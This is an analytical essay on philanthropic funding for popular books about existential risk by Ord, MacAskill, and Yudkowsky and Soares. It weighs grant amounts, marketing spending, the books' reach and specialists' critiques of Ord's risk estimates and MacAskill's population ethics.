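# Should philanthropy fund popular books on existential risk?

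## What did philanthropy pay for?

Since 2020, foundations and nonprofits have spent charitable money on getting a few popular books about humanity's survival to readers. The first was *The Precipice* (2020) by Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford. It is about existential risks, which are risks of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future potential. A worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow would count, even if it killed no one. Ord discusses risks including nuclear war, climate change, engineered pandemics and advanced AI, and argues that humanity puts far too little effort into preventing them.

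William MacAskill, another Oxford philosopher, published *What We Owe the Future* two years later. In it he argues for longtermism, which he defined in *Announcing What We Owe The Future* (2022) as the view that making the long-term future go better is "a key moral priority of our time". One of the book's ten chapters is about extinction. Others cover how moral values change and might become fixed, the collapse or stagnation of civilisation, and whether it is good to bring more happy people into existence.

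The third book, a more recent comparison, is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Yudkowsky and Soares (2025). They argue that a sufficiently smart AI would develop goals that conflict with ours and would easily win the conflict. Neither is an academic philosopher; both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit.

Ord and MacAskill helped found effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good with money and careers. Most of the documented money for their books came through the movement's institutions. Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, made most of the published grants. Much of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The Forethought Foundation, a nonprofit project that MacAskill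 then directed, ran the campaign for *What We Owe the Future*. Its spending appears in the accounts of Effective Ventures, the British charity that housed it. Until August 2022 that charity was called the Centre for Effective Altruism, a name one of its projects still uses.

### What a publisher pays for and what a donor can add

All three are trade books, meaning that a commercial publisher chose and edited them and sells them to the general public through bookshops. Trade publishers do not use peer review, in which independent specialists assess a work before publication. Under the usual contract, the publisher pays the author an advance, covers editing, design, printing and distribution, and assigns a publicist for the weeks around the launch. The publisher also takes the financial risk and sets the price.

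Publishers allocate publicity according to how well they expect a book to sell, and most authors do much of the promotion themselves. Adams, who has published with large houses, with small ones and independently, writes in *The Book Marketing Scam That Went the Extra Mile* that promotion is the most important part of the process in every case. Donors can therefore contribute at almost any stage. They can pay for research assistants and fact-checkers before publication, outside publicists and advertising around the launch, and free copies, reading groups and essay contests afterwards. Publishers would never fund some of this, since they have little reason to give a student $15,000 for an essay. Other spending overlaps with the publisher's own work and should be judged by its counterfactual effect, the difference it made compared with what would have happened without it. If the publisher would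 have hired a publicist anyway, a donor who hires one has mostly saved the publisher money.

Nonprofit staff did much of the work on MacAskill's book. Effective Ventures Foundation (UK)'s *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements* lists "finalising, publishing and marketing" it as an objective for Forethought in the year to June 2022, so they helped to finish the manuscript as well as sell it. The publisher seems to have changed little. In *WWOTF*, a forum post, Aaron asked MacAskill's team what the publisher had cut. A colleague who had joined Forethought in mid-2021 knew of no cuts or other significant changes made because of the publisher, at least since then.

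### Open Philanthropy's published grants

In January 2020, shortly before *The Precipice* came out, Open Philanthropy recommended two grants to the Centre for Effective Altruism to promote the book. The Centre hoped it would inform people inside and outside the effective altruism movement about longtermism. Open Philanthropy later agreed to reimburse the Stanford Existential Risk Initiative for copies to give to conference attendees.

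The larger sums went to the Eon Essay Contest, a competition for essays on Ord's book. Niharika Singh ran the first round, and Open Philanthropy's grants paid for prizes, copies of the book to mail to contestants and contractors to review the entries (*Eon Essay Contest*, 2021). Open Philanthropy funded a second round in 2023 and a third in 2024. Good Ventures' *Eon Essay Contest* (2024) page also lists the 2024 grant. According to CollegeXpress' *Eon Essay Contest on The Precipice* listing, students aged 13 to 24 had to read the book and write up to 1,200 words on a set question. One winner received $15,000, three received $5,000 each and six received $2,000 each, for a total of $42,000. If the prizes were the same in 2023 or 2024, they took up a little over half of that year's grant. By October 2024 Singh worked at Open Philanthropy, as the organisers disclosed in *Position* (2024), an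 advertisement for a new administrator.

Open Philanthropy published one grant for *What We Owe the Future*, to Michael West for another essay contest, to pay for prizes, books, marketing and judges. For comparison, it also funded publicity for two other books. It contracted with Brian Christian to promote *The Alignment Problem*, about making AI systems do what people intend, in the hope of interesting academics and others in the subject. It also paid for a publicity assistant for *The Long View*, Richard Fisher's book on long-term thinking.

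| Book | What the money was for | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| *The Precipice* | Promotion, January 2020 (two grants) | $38,350 |
| *The Precipice* | Copies for the Stanford conference | $9,931, or up to $24,000 |
| *The Precipice* | Eon Essay Contest, October 2021 (two grants) | $195,470 or $240,000 |
| *The Precipice* | Eon Essay Contest, January 2023 | $73,000 |
| *The Precipice* | Eon Essay Contest, March 2024 | $76,382 |
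| *What We Owe the Future* | Essay contest | $80,500 |
| *The Alignment Problem* | Promotion by the author | $60,859 |
| *The Long View* | Publicity assistant | $45,000 |

The funders' records give different figures for two of the grants for *The Precipice*. Open Philanthropy approved up to $24,000 for the conference copies, while Good Ventures lists $9,931. An earlier copy of Open Philanthropy's grant page for the first Eon contest lists $240,000, and a later copy lists $195,470. The lower figure is probably closer to the final cost in both cases, though neither funder explains the change.

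The grants for *The Precipice* total between about $393,000 and $452,000, depending on the version. More than four-fifths of that went to contests. Direct publicity cost $38,350, less than Open Philanthropy later paid for one assistant on *The Long View*. Judging by the published grants, philanthropy mainly paid to give students a reason to read and write about Ord's book, over several years and mostly well after its launch.

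These figures are minimums. Open Philanthropy noted on the page for Christian's book that it does not usually publish its contractor agreements, so there may be others like that one. Copies also reached readers through channels whose spending nobody has broken down by title. In the year to June 2022, Effective Ventures Foundation (UK) held a separate fund of Open Philanthropy money for book distribution, which took in £164,464 and spent £36,708. Its Centre for Effective Altruism project made more than 160 small grants to local groups for books and other things. Open Philanthropy's $653,072 grant to Tlön, a translation organisation, is bigger than any single award in the table, but it should not be counted as spending on these books because it covers writing on AI safety, global catastrophic risks and effective altruism in general.

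### The campaign for *What We Owe the Future*

The most heavily promoted of the philosophers' books has a surprisingly small entry, an $80,500 contest, because the campaign itself ran through Forethought and its costs appear in charity accounts instead of on a grant page.

MacAskill explained the strategy openly in the launch announcement. He asked supporters to order early because advance orders count towards first-week sales for the *New York Times* bestseller list and persuade booksellers to stock more copies. He wanted to use the launch to promote longtermism to journalists and other influential people. In Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, Scott Alexander recalled ordering a copy in March 2022 because the movement's leaders had asked everyone to, then being puzzled when it arrived.

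The campaign team held back its giveaways before the launch. In *What are great marketing ideas to encourage pre-orders*, a team member explained that "organic" sales, in orders of 20 copies or fewer, were critical during that period, and that large giveaways like those of *The Precipice* would be easier afterwards. The campaign also used paid advertising. In *Call off the EAs*, Tae complained that a friend kept seeing the advertisements and was growing more suspicious of the movement as a result. Forethought's advertising coordinator replied that the team was trying hard not to saturate its audience. Other people in the discussion described sponsored slots on podcasts and YouTube channels, and one had heard published authors complain privately about how well funded the campaign was.

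None of them gave a sum. The best figure is in Effective Ventures Foundation (UK)'s accounts for the year to 30 June 2022, which list £1,660,504 of marketing costs for Forethought. That is about $2.2 million at the year's average rate of roughly $1.33 to the pound, or around five times all the published grants for *The Precipice*. Marketing made up more than 60 percent of Forethought's direct costs of £2,621,385, and salaries, the next largest item, came to £506,220. Including grants to other people and a share of the charity's overheads, Forethought spent £3,949,494 in total.

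The marketing figure is only a rough guide to spending on the book, for three reasons. First, it covers all of Forethought, which also supported academic research and fellowships, although the book was probably the only thing the project advertised on that scale. Second, it combines the British charity with its American affiliate, which paid for some of the book's marketing. Third, the accounting year ended almost seven weeks before the American launch on 16 August 2022. Effective Ventures counts a cost once it has an obligation to pay, so the figure may include August advertising that Forethought had already committed to. It excludes anything the team decided to buy after the year ended, and the large giveaways were due after that date.

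The next year's accounts are of limited use, because the British charity no longer reported jointly with the American one and did not publish a marketing figure for Forethought. Effective Ventures Foundation (UK)'s *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements* for the year to June 2023, the launch year, puts Forethought's total spending at £1,733,458, down from £1,964,417 for the British side alone the year before. This included promoting the paperback and new translations in Sweden, Germany, Spain and Finland, as well as unrelated work such as research on AI governance.

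The same accounts include £119,614 in royalties that the charity earned from *What We Owe the Future* that year, and £12,136 from *The Precipice*. That is about 7 percent of one year's marketing bill, so the campaign did not pay for itself in royalties.

It is less clear who paid for the campaign. Forethought's fund finished the 2022 accounting year £2,077,067 in deficit, nearly all of it on the American side. Effective Ventures said that a grant agreed after the year's end had covered the deficit, but did not name the donor. Open Philanthropy, by far the charity's largest funder, is an obvious candidate, but that is a guess.

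### The $10 million claim

The philosopher Émile Torres, a former longtermist and now a persistent critic, has given a much larger figure. *What "longtermism" gets wrong about climate change* (Torres, 2022), published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* on 22 November 2022, put the book's promotional budget at roughly $10 million. A reader commenting on the article asked how MacAskill had managed to "get" $10,000,000 to promote a book, treating the reported budget as money he had received.

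Torres gave a fuller version the following month in *The Grift Brothers*, an angry Truthdig article about MacAskill and Sam Bankman-Fried, the effective altruist donor whose cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, had just collapsed. According to an unnamed person with direct knowledge, MacAskill had hired several public relations firms, one of them at $12,000 a month. The same person told Torres that the team had "even floated" a ceiling of $10 million for the total promotional budget, thanks partly to support from Moskovitz. This claim is much weaker than the first version, because the team may have considered a $10 million ceiling and then spent far less.

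Doubters on effective altruist forums replied that, at $12,000 a month each, MacAskill would have had to hire nearly 140 firms for six months to spend $10 million. The arithmetic is right but doesn't settle much, because publicists' fees are only one part of a campaign's costs. The marketing costs in the 2022 accounts would have paid for about 30 firms on those terms, but Torres's source spoke only of "several", so most of the money probably went on other things. Some doubters also asked whether the $10 million included the publisher's own promotion, a fair question that nobody has answered.

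The accounts provide a better test. If marketing cost $2.2 million up to June 2022, and if everything the British charity spent on Forethought in the following year (about $2.1 million) also went on promoting the book, which is far too generous an assumption, the American affiliate would still have had to spend about $5.7 million on promotion that year for the total to reach $10 million. Its entire spending on Forethought the year before was about $2.6 million. Copies bought by other groups would add to the total, and nobody can rule out the extra $5.7 million without the affiliate's figures for 2023, but there is no documentary evidence for spending on that scale.

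A published total would settle the argument, but neither MacAskill nor Forethought appears to have released one. Members of the book's team contested Torres's *Bulletin* article, but not over the budget. In *A letter to the Bulletin of Atomic Scientists*, one of them demanded a correction to the claim that MacAskill had misrepresented taking advice from five climate experts, and the *Bulletin* declined to make one. The team's silence on the budget is neither a confirmation nor a denial. For now, we can say only that Forethought spent about £1.66 million on marketing in the year before the launch, presumably almost all of it for this book, and an unknown amount after that. The $10 million figure rests on one anonymous source, who was describing a possible limit.

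### Who paid for the 2025 book?

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has a commercial publisher, Little, Brown, but its authors' own institute, MIRI, did much of the promotion. In a newsletter before the launch, also titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, MIRI called the book its "major attempt to warn the policy world and the general public about AI". It offered online events with the authors to people who pre-ordered, and invited volunteers to compete in designing advertisements. Afterwards, MIRI (2025) described the book as the main recent focus of its communications team, which had spent substantial time preparing for publication, running the launch and arranging interviews.

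MIRI has not said how much any of this cost, so there is no figure to compare with the £1.66 million. No grantmaker seems to have published a grant for the book like those for Ord's. Much of the cost was presumably staff time, which MIRI's donors had paid for whether or not they had a book in mind. The campaign was therefore philanthropic in the same broad sense as MacAskill's, since a nonprofit used its resources to support a trade book.

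MIRI's 2025 fundraiser raised general support for an institute that also does other work, and the donations arrived months after the book's September launch, so they were not the book's budget. In December 2025, MIRI was running its first fundraiser in six years, with a target of $6 million and a grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another funder of work on existential risk, to match the first $1.6 million (MIRI, 2025). *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* reports $1,802,437 in direct donations and $3,409,437 with the matching money. The book featured prominently in the appeal and may well have helped it.

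## Whom did the books reach, and what did they change?

MacAskill's team and MIRI both asked supporters to preorder their books months before publication. Preorders count as first-week sales, so orders placed over five months can all contribute to one week's bestseller ranking.

In his launch announcement, MacAskill said that a place on the bestseller list matters because many people use the list to choose what to buy, and because it brings more opportunities for press coverage. He cited a 2004 study in which making the list raised sales by 57 percent for first-time authors, but by only 13 or 14 percent for the average book over its first year. The lower figure fits his case better, because he had already published *Doing Good Better* (2015), an introduction to effective altruism.

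Advance orders also persuade shops to stock a book. MacAskill worried that booksellers would see his as "just another philosophy book", buy very few copies and make no effort to sell them. He thought they might even run out, as they had with *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom's book on the dangers of advanced AI, after Elon Musk tweeted about it. In 2026, 80,000 Hours, an effective altruism nonprofit that gives career advice, similarly asked its keenest supporters to avoid Amazon when buying its own book, so that a wider range of shops would stock it.

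A book's first-week sales ranking partly measures how well the author's supporters are organised. Someone who orders the book because the leaders of their movement asked them to probably already knows its ideas.

In his Astral Codex Ten review, Scott Alexander suggested, half joking, that a book's contents hardly matter, and repeated an academic's remark that writing one is "an excuse to have a public relations campaign". A publicist can more easily interest talk shows in the author of a forthcoming book than in a philosopher with an argument. MacAskill's coverage fits this description. The *New Yorker*, *The Atlantic*, the BBC and NPR featured him and his book, and Ezra Klein, Tim Ferriss and Sam Harris interviewed him.

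If Alexander is right, sales figures miss most of the audience, because far more people hear an interview than read the book behind it. But authors can get interviews without a new book. Harris also had MacAskill on his podcast in 2020, when MacAskill had no new book to promote. The number of people discovering effective altruism through podcasts rose sharply that year, and Open Philanthropy noted that about 60 percent of the podcast listeners in one survey named Harris's show.

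### Copies sold and given away

Nobody seems to have published a sales total for any of the three books. In *Copies sold of What We Owe the Future*, a forum user asked for a rough figure or a way to estimate one.

Royalties are a poor guide to how many copies a book sold. Effective Ventures earned £119,614, or about $144,000, in royalties from *What We Owe the Future* in the year to June 2023. Hachette Book Group, the publisher, lists the book at $32. Authors often receive 10 to 15 percent of a hardback's price, which would put sales at 30,000 to 45,000 copies. The real number could be much higher, because publishers pay royalties only after sales have covered the advance. If the charity counted part of the advance as royalties, the estimate is almost useless. For comparison, 80,000 Hours estimates that its self-published 2017 career guide found about 60,000 readers, and Penguin hopes the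 new version will reach about 200,000 within two years.

Information on bestseller placings is almost as patchy. Hachette Book Group calls MacAskill's book an instant *New York Times* bestseller but doesn't give its position. MIRI says *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* reached number seven on the nonfiction list. *The Precipice* came out in March 2020, and the pandemic kept Ord from touring. It still attracted serious reviews, and The Nile, an online bookshop, quotes praise from the *New Yorker*, the *Spectator* and the *Sunday Times* on its page for the paperback.

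The 2025 book probably had the widest press coverage. MIRI's *“If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies” release day!* lists a *New York Times* profile of Yudkowsky, a long excerpt in *The Atlantic* and an appearance by Soares on Steve Bannon's podcast, all by the day of publication. *The Guardian*, *The Times* and Bloomberg also reviewed or discussed the book. By December, MIRI put the audience for Yudkowsky's and Soares's interviews and appearances in the millions, though view counts can include repeat viewers and people who soon stopped watching. Translations of the book were under way at its launch, and MacAskill's book had at least four by mid-2023.

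Free copies may rival sales in number. 80,000 Hours offers to post a free copy of Ord's *The Precipice* to anyone who joins its newsletter, and it now lets new subscribers choose from several titles, including MacAskill's. It spent about $1.04 million on free books in 2022. If each copy cost $10 to $15 to buy and post, that would be roughly 70,000 to 100,000 books, but 80,000 Hours has not said how many were by Ord or MacAskill.

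Student groups gave out copies too. In March 2023, Open Philanthropy recommended a $75,617 grant to reimburse student organisers who bought *What We Owe the Future* for reading groups and events, according to Longterm Wiki's *Effective Ventures Foundation USA* page. That would pay for about 2,400 copies at full price. Open Philanthropy made a separate reimbursement grant to the British charity, so its published spending on the book went beyond the $80,500 essay contest.

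A free copy is weaker evidence of a new reader than a sale, because people who pay $32 for a book usually intend to read it, while people who tick a box may not. Newsletter subscribers have also already found an organisation that promotes these ideas. Referrals go both ways, since Basic Books' website for *What We Owe The Future* invites readers to sign up for the 80,000 Hours newsletter.

Effective Ventures Foundation (UK) concluded in its accounts that *What We Owe the Future* "sold well" and had promoted the ideas of effective altruism and longtermism effectively. It finished those accounts at least eleven months after the launch, so it presumably had sales figures, but it published none. It was also assessing its own project, and MacAskill, the book's author, was one of its trustees.

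### Did the books change anyone's career?

The best evidence on careers comes from asking people in the field how they entered it. Between September and November 2020, Open Philanthropy surveyed 217 people, most of whom were doing longtermist work or interested in it. Rose explains in *Introduction & Takeaways* that staff and advisers mostly invited people whose careers they expected to do an unusual amount of good.

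In Open Philanthropy's survey, respondents first described, without prompting, what had most increased the good they expected to do, and picked their top four factors. They then rated 34 organisations, written works and discussion groups on a scale from hindering them a lot to helping them a lot, and named the three that had helped most. Of the credit respondents gave these 34 influences, 20 to 30 percent went to written works and 60 to 70 percent to organisations. When Open Philanthropy included conversations with particular people, the share for written works fell to about 15 percent.

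Writing can draw people into this work. Through their writing, Bostrom, Yudkowsky and the philosopher Peter Singer each influenced the respondents as much as some whole organisations did. Yudkowsky did so with blog posts and a Harry Potter fan novel, which he gave away online years before he had a commercial publisher.

Open Philanthropy published only the top ten scores on each measure, and *The Precipice* is not among the influences it singled out. That absence tells us very little about Ord's book, because it had been out for about six months and Rose thought that most of the influences people described dated from 2015 to 2018.

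Later surveys by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, are more useful. The organisation regularly asks people in the effective altruism movement where they first heard of it. More than 3,500 people took part in 2022, the year MacAskill launched *What We Owe the Future*. Sleegers and Moss report in *EA Survey 2022* that 13.1 percent had first heard of the movement through a book, article or blog post. Among books, Singer's were by far the most common answer, followed by *Doing Good Better*.

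Of the 2,078 respondents to the 2024 survey, 111 said that a particular book had introduced them to effective altruism. For 33 of them the book was *Doing Good Better*, for 23 it was Singer's *The Life You Can Save*, and for 10 it was his *The Most Good You Can Do*. Yudkowsky's fan novel came next, with five. *What We Owe the Future* had been out for more than two years by then and *The Precipice* for more than four, but neither was among the leading titles, so each presumably introduced five respondents or fewer.

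That is a disappointing result for two books with so much money behind them. There was no sign of a surge in new readers among recent recruits either, since books, articles and blog posts had introduced about 9 percent of the newest members, compared with 12.7 percent of respondents overall.

However, the question was a poor test of *The Precipice*. Ord wrote about existential risk, so his book may have changed what existing members worked on without introducing them to the movement. Such changes are common. An earlier analysis by Rethink Priorities found that about 60 percent of longtermist respondents had once prioritized a different cause. Books also seem to matter more after the first encounter. In 2024, 36 percent of highly engaged members said a book had been important in getting them involved, but Rethink Priorities did not publish a breakdown by title.

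The surveys also miss people who read Ord or MacAskill and went to work on AI or pandemics without joining the movement. Respondents who were influenced by a book may also credit something else. A person who heard MacAskill promoting his book on a podcast would probably answer "podcast". One who finished the book, followed the link on its website and got careers advice might well answer "80,000 Hours".

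Other problems make books in general look more influential than they are. Rose warned that Open Philanthropy's data mainly cover success stories, since the sample would not have included people whom the ideas had put off altogether. Readers who stayed may already have been sympathetic and might have found the same work some other way. People are also unreliable about their own histories. Among 50 respondents Rose looked at closely, about a fifth contradicted themselves, naming one influence among the most important in their lives and then ranking a different one above it a few pages later (Open Philanthropy).

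One argument for the student contests is the age of the people they reach. Open Philanthropy's respondents first came across these ideas at 20 on average, and thought 16 would have been the best age for them personally (Rose). The Eon contest was open to both 16- and 20-year-olds. Nobody has published a follow-up of its entrants, so we don't know whether reading *The Precipice* for a chance to win $15,000 led any of them into the field.

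Influence may take longer to appear. Effective Ventures Foundation (UK) expected *What We Owe the Future* to have "a long tail", as *Doing Good Better* had. The surveys support this for the earlier book, which was still the most common answer nine years after publication. But *Doing Good Better* is an introduction to effective altruism, so it is a natural answer to a question about effective altruism. *What We Owe the Future* was also launched in America less than three months before FTX collapsed, and MacAskill's links to Bankman-Fried probably discouraged people from recommending it.

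### Attention from governments

Boris Johnson, then Britain's prime minister, quoted Ord in a speech about climate change at the UN General Assembly in September 2021. The quotation is evidence that Ord's ideas had reached the prime minister's office, but it is hard to connect to any decision. Johnson was about to host a major climate summit and would have made much the same case without Ord.

Ord's author biography on AbeBooks' *Toby Ord* page lists the World Health Organization, the World Bank, the US National Intelligence Council and the British prime minister's office among the bodies he has advised. It also describes *The Precipice* as new, so this advising apparently came before the book's release and did not result from its success.

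MIRI makes a more direct claim for its book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Several members of Congress told the institute that the book had a valuable impact on their thinking, and MIRI's staff found their meetings with policymakers much more productive than a year earlier. MIRI did not name the members or point to a vote or bill that had changed, and it acknowledged that it was too early to tell how much of this would lead to action. Politicians also have good reason to be polite about a book when they meet its author.

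Some official invitations are easier to verify. In late 2025 a committee of the Canadian House of Commons invited MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, to testify, and the scientific advisers to the UN Secretary-General invited a MIRI researcher to speak about AI verification. But MIRI's governance team had been giving governments technical advice since at least 2024, so the book may have had little to do with either invitation.

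### Public opinion

MIRI reported that mainstream coverage of the AI industry now routinely mentions the possibility of rogue superintelligence, and that the friends and strangers its staff talk to are much more aware of the problem. This may well be true, but AI also advanced quickly over the same period, and news of this would have worried people even if Yudkowsky and Soares hadn't written a book. Staff impressions can't separate the book's effect from that of the news, especially when the staff spend their days talking to people about the danger.

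MIRI seems to be aware of the gap. It hoped to hire someone in 2026 to measure which kinds of communication and argument work. When a commenter on the fundraising post asked how MIRI could tell which of its projects had succeeded, an employee replied, in a personal capacity, that the book "feels like a slam dunk".

The nearest thing to a measure of public awareness for the philosophers' books is how many people have heard of 80,000 Hours, the largest single entry point into effective altruism, which has posted free copies of both books to its subscribers. In 2026 it cited surveys suggesting that more than 95 percent of college graduates had never heard of it. That is discouraging, although people can worry about human extinction without knowing of a careers charity. Graduates are among the people most likely to read a book by an Oxford philosopher, and very few of them seem to have heard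 of the organisation that both campaigns relied on to turn readers into recruits.

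## How well did the books stand up to specialists?

Trade books don't go through peer review, so Ord and MacAskill arranged their own checks. Ord had research assistants and asked specialists to read drafts. Pummer (2020) points out in *Review of The Precipice* that the main text fills only about 250 of the book's 480 pages, and the rest is notes, references and appendices. MacAskill went further. He says in his introduction to *What We Owe the Future* that he and his team put more than ten years of full-time work into the book between them, including almost two years of fact-checking. A member of the team said in a comment under Torres's article in the *Bulletin* that they had asked 106 experts for feedback.

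In peer review, an editor chooses the referees, who are usually anonymous, and can refuse to publish until the author has answered them. Ord and MacAskill chose their own readers and decided which advice to take, and nobody outside the two teams knows what the experts objected to. The books may well have been checked for small factual errors more thoroughly than most academic monographs, because referees rarely have time to look up every figure. But the books' central arguments faced a weaker test than peer review, because no reader could block publication.

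Torres complained about the five climate experts named in MacAskill's acknowledgements. MacAskill's team replied that it had contacted four of them, and that the fifth had been too busy to help and was listed by mistake. That clears MacAskill of inventing advisers, but readers can't tell from an acknowledgement which passages an expert saw or whether the expert agreed with them.

### Ord's one in six

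The most quoted claim in *The Precipice* is that humanity has a one-in-six chance of suffering an existential catastrophe in the next 100 years. The term covers extinction, permanent dystopia and a collapse from which civilisation never recovers.

| Source of risk | Ord's estimate for the next 100 years |
|---|---|
| AI whose goals conflict with ours | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
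| Unforeseen human-caused risks | 1 in 30 |
| Other human-caused risks, such as dystopia and nanotechnology | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Naturally arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |

If these risks are independent, they combine to about 18 percent, close to one in six. AI makes up more than half of the total. Nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage together add only about a quarter of a percentage point, so a critic could show Ord was wrong about all three and barely change the headline figure.

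The evidence is best for natural risks, which are also the smallest. Humanity has survived asteroids, supervolcanoes and exploding stars for about 2,000 centuries, and Ord infers that natural risks total less than one in 2,000 per century. No similar record exists for AI. Drawing on the views of AI researchers, Ord gives roughly even odds that AI will surpass human abilities this century. He puts the chance of catastrophe if it does at one in five, but that number is his own judgement.

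Ord told readers not to treat the estimates as objective or precise, and said that each could easily be three times too high or too low. If every estimate were wrong by that much in the same direction, the total could be as low as 6 percent or as high as 47 percent. MichaelA (2020), in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, admired the book but found even this margin surprisingly narrow for such a speculative subject. He also couldn't tell what Ord's one-in-ten estimate for AI included. Ord mostly describes a system that seizes power, but he also mentions deliberate misuse and a slow handover of control, without saying whether the estimate covers them.

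Pummer, a philosopher at the University of St Andrews, thought a reader more sceptical about unprecedented events could arrive at an estimate of one in 1,000. Surveys suggest that estimates can differ this much. titotal's *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* describes one in which AI experts put the chance of human extinction within five years anywhere from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* concludes that governments shouldn't rely on such forecasts at all, though it accepts that they have to set priorities somehow and that firm evidence may arrive too late.

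There may also be a bias towards high numbers. When people rank many uncertain risks, the top-ranked ones tend to be those they have overestimated most, a problem known as the optimizer's curse. titotal (2026) built a simple model of this in *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?*, while warning that the article was not rigorous or written by an expert in the field. The mechanism is real, but the size of the effect depends on how large and how random the errors are, and nobody knows either. Ord also had reasons unrelated to chance for ranking AI first.

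Torres (2022) offers a less charitable explanation for the one in six figure in *Selling "longtermism"*, suggesting that Ord "pulled it out of a hat" and chose it because it is the odds of Russian roulette. On this account, the figure is easy to remember, frightening enough to attract money and not so frightening that people give up. For contrast, Torres cites the futurist Bruce Tonn, who put the chance of extinction at one in tens of millions or lower. But Tonn was estimating extinction alone, while Ord also included collapse and dystopia.

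The comparison with Russian roulette certainly helped Ord publicise his estimate of one in six, but Torres offers no evidence that Ord chose the number to fit the comparison. The total follows from Ord's estimates for separate risks, so he would have had to adjust those to reach it. He could have, since they are judgements too, but the same suspicion would apply to anyone who published a guess.

### Is the climate estimate too high?

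David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, is a more formidable critic because he accepts much of the longtermists' moral theory. He spent three years at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, which has close links to effective altruism, and came to think longtermists greatly overestimate the risks. In Pierson and Gibert's podcast episode *David Thorstad*, he praised effective altruism's work on poverty and health but said its turn towards the far future had taken it away from good evidence.

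On his blog, Thorstad argues that Ord never properly supported his one in 1,000 estimate for climate change. Thorstad relies partly on *Climate change and longtermism*, a book-length report by John Halstead, who is an effective altruist. Halstead puts the most likely warming at around 2.7°C and the chance of 4°C at about 5 percent. Thorstad reviewed the ways warming might destroy civilisation, including crop failure, heat stress, rising seas and runaway heating, and found no credible scientific case that any would do so in the near term.

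Ord was concerned about extreme warming. When he wrote the book, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) thought that doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would probably warm the planet by 1.5 to 4.5°C, which left about a one in six chance of more. In *The Precipice Revisited*, a February 2024 talk, Ord said that climate risk had fallen because the IPCC had narrowed its likely range to 2.5 to 4°C and the world was no longer heading for the highest emissions that scientists had modelled.

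A commenter on the forum version of *The Precipice Revisited* objected that Ord had left out the third part of the calculation, the damage done by each degree of warming, which the IPCC now thought was worse. A reply, apparently from Ord, agreed that "mixed" might be a better description. So he moved towards Thorstad's view of the physical science, and then partly back. Neither of them has shown how to convert degrees of warming into a probability that civilisation never recovers. Thorstad is right that Ord's figure has little support, but a much lower figure would also need a model of how societies collapse, and nobody has a good one.

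Ord gave no new numbers in 2024. He thought nuclear risk had risen, because Russia had invaded Ukraine, the last major arms treaty was due to expire and the field had lost its largest donor. He saw changes in both directions for pandemics and AI. But he had rounded most of his estimates to the nearest factor of ten, and none had changed by that much. This is a fair answer to people who wanted an update, but it also means that the figures are too coarse to show the effect of a major war in Europe.

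### Does a high risk make prevention more important?

Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, argues that higher risk often weakens the case for reducing it, contrary to what readers of *The Precipice* naturally assume. In the simplest version of his model, every century carries the same risk *r* of catastrophe, and each century that humanity survives has the value *v*. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* raises the chance of surviving it by *f* × *r*. Because the same danger returns every century, the future gained lasts only 1/*r* centuries on average, so it is worth *v*/*r*. The value of the cut is therefore *f* × *r* × *v*/*r* = *f* × *v*, which does not depend on *r*.

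Removing all of this century's risk would therefore be worth one century of human life, whether the risk was one in six or one in 6,000. That is a lot, but far less than the trillions of future lives that longtermists usually have in mind. If the risk stayed at one in six every century, humanity could expect to last only about six centuries.

Ord can avoid this result because he doesn't think the risk will stay constant. His book describes a dangerous period that humanity might leave behind by reaching what he calls existential security, when risk is low and stays low. Surviving this century could then open up an immense future. Thorstad accepts the logic but doubts that risk will fall by several orders of magnitude and stay there for good. The argument for spending heavily on the far future therefore depends less on Ord's one-in-six estimate than on his less famous prediction about risk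 in later centuries.

Pummer's main complaint was about the ethics. Ord offers five arguments for protecting humanity, based on the interests of people alive today, the interests of future generations, our debt to the past, humanity's virtues and its possible uniqueness in the universe. He suggests that most moral questions can wait until we are safe, but Pummer replied that some can't. Many philosophers believe that it is bad to create a miserable life but not good to create a happy one. On that view, a long future would add countless miserable lives that the happy ones could not make up for, and a peaceful extinction might even be preferable.

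Ord answers that we should keep our options open, since our descendants could still choose extinction if they became convinced it was right. Pummer pointed out that survival can close options too, because humanity might become trapped in a dystopia that it could neither improve nor end. He thought that people with different moral views agree more widely on avoiding permanent dystopia than on avoiding extinction, which would change which risks deserve most attention. He didn't conclude that extinction would be fine, and he called Ord's book the best starting place for philosophers who want to work on the subject.

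Academic journals also reviewed the book, including the *Journal of Applied Philosophy* (in a review by Martin Sand), *Bioethics* in 2022 and the *American Catholic Philosophical Quarterly* in 2023. These reviews came too late to change the text.

### MacAskill's critics

Kieran Setiya, a philosopher at MIT, focused on population ethics when he reviewed *What We Owe the Future* in the *Boston Review*. Many people feel that making someone happy is good, but that creating an additional happy person is neither good nor bad. Philosophers call this the intuition of neutrality. Setiya observed that if this intuition is correct, the longtermists' arithmetic fails, because the quadrillions of people who would never exist don't count as a loss.

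In his Astral Codex Ten review, Scott Alexander retells MacAskill's argument against neutrality. It starts with a child whose medical condition is just bad enough that having the child is exactly neutral. Having a healthy child instead would be better than neutral, so it must be good.

This works only if "neutral" is an exact point on a scale. Defenders of neutrality can compare it instead to the choice between two very different careers. Neither is better, but they aren't exactly equal either, because adding a dollar to one salary wouldn't make that career the better one. Similarly, having either child could be neutral even though one outcome is better than the other. But this reply makes many outcomes impossible to rank, including some that combine an obvious harm with the creation of new people.

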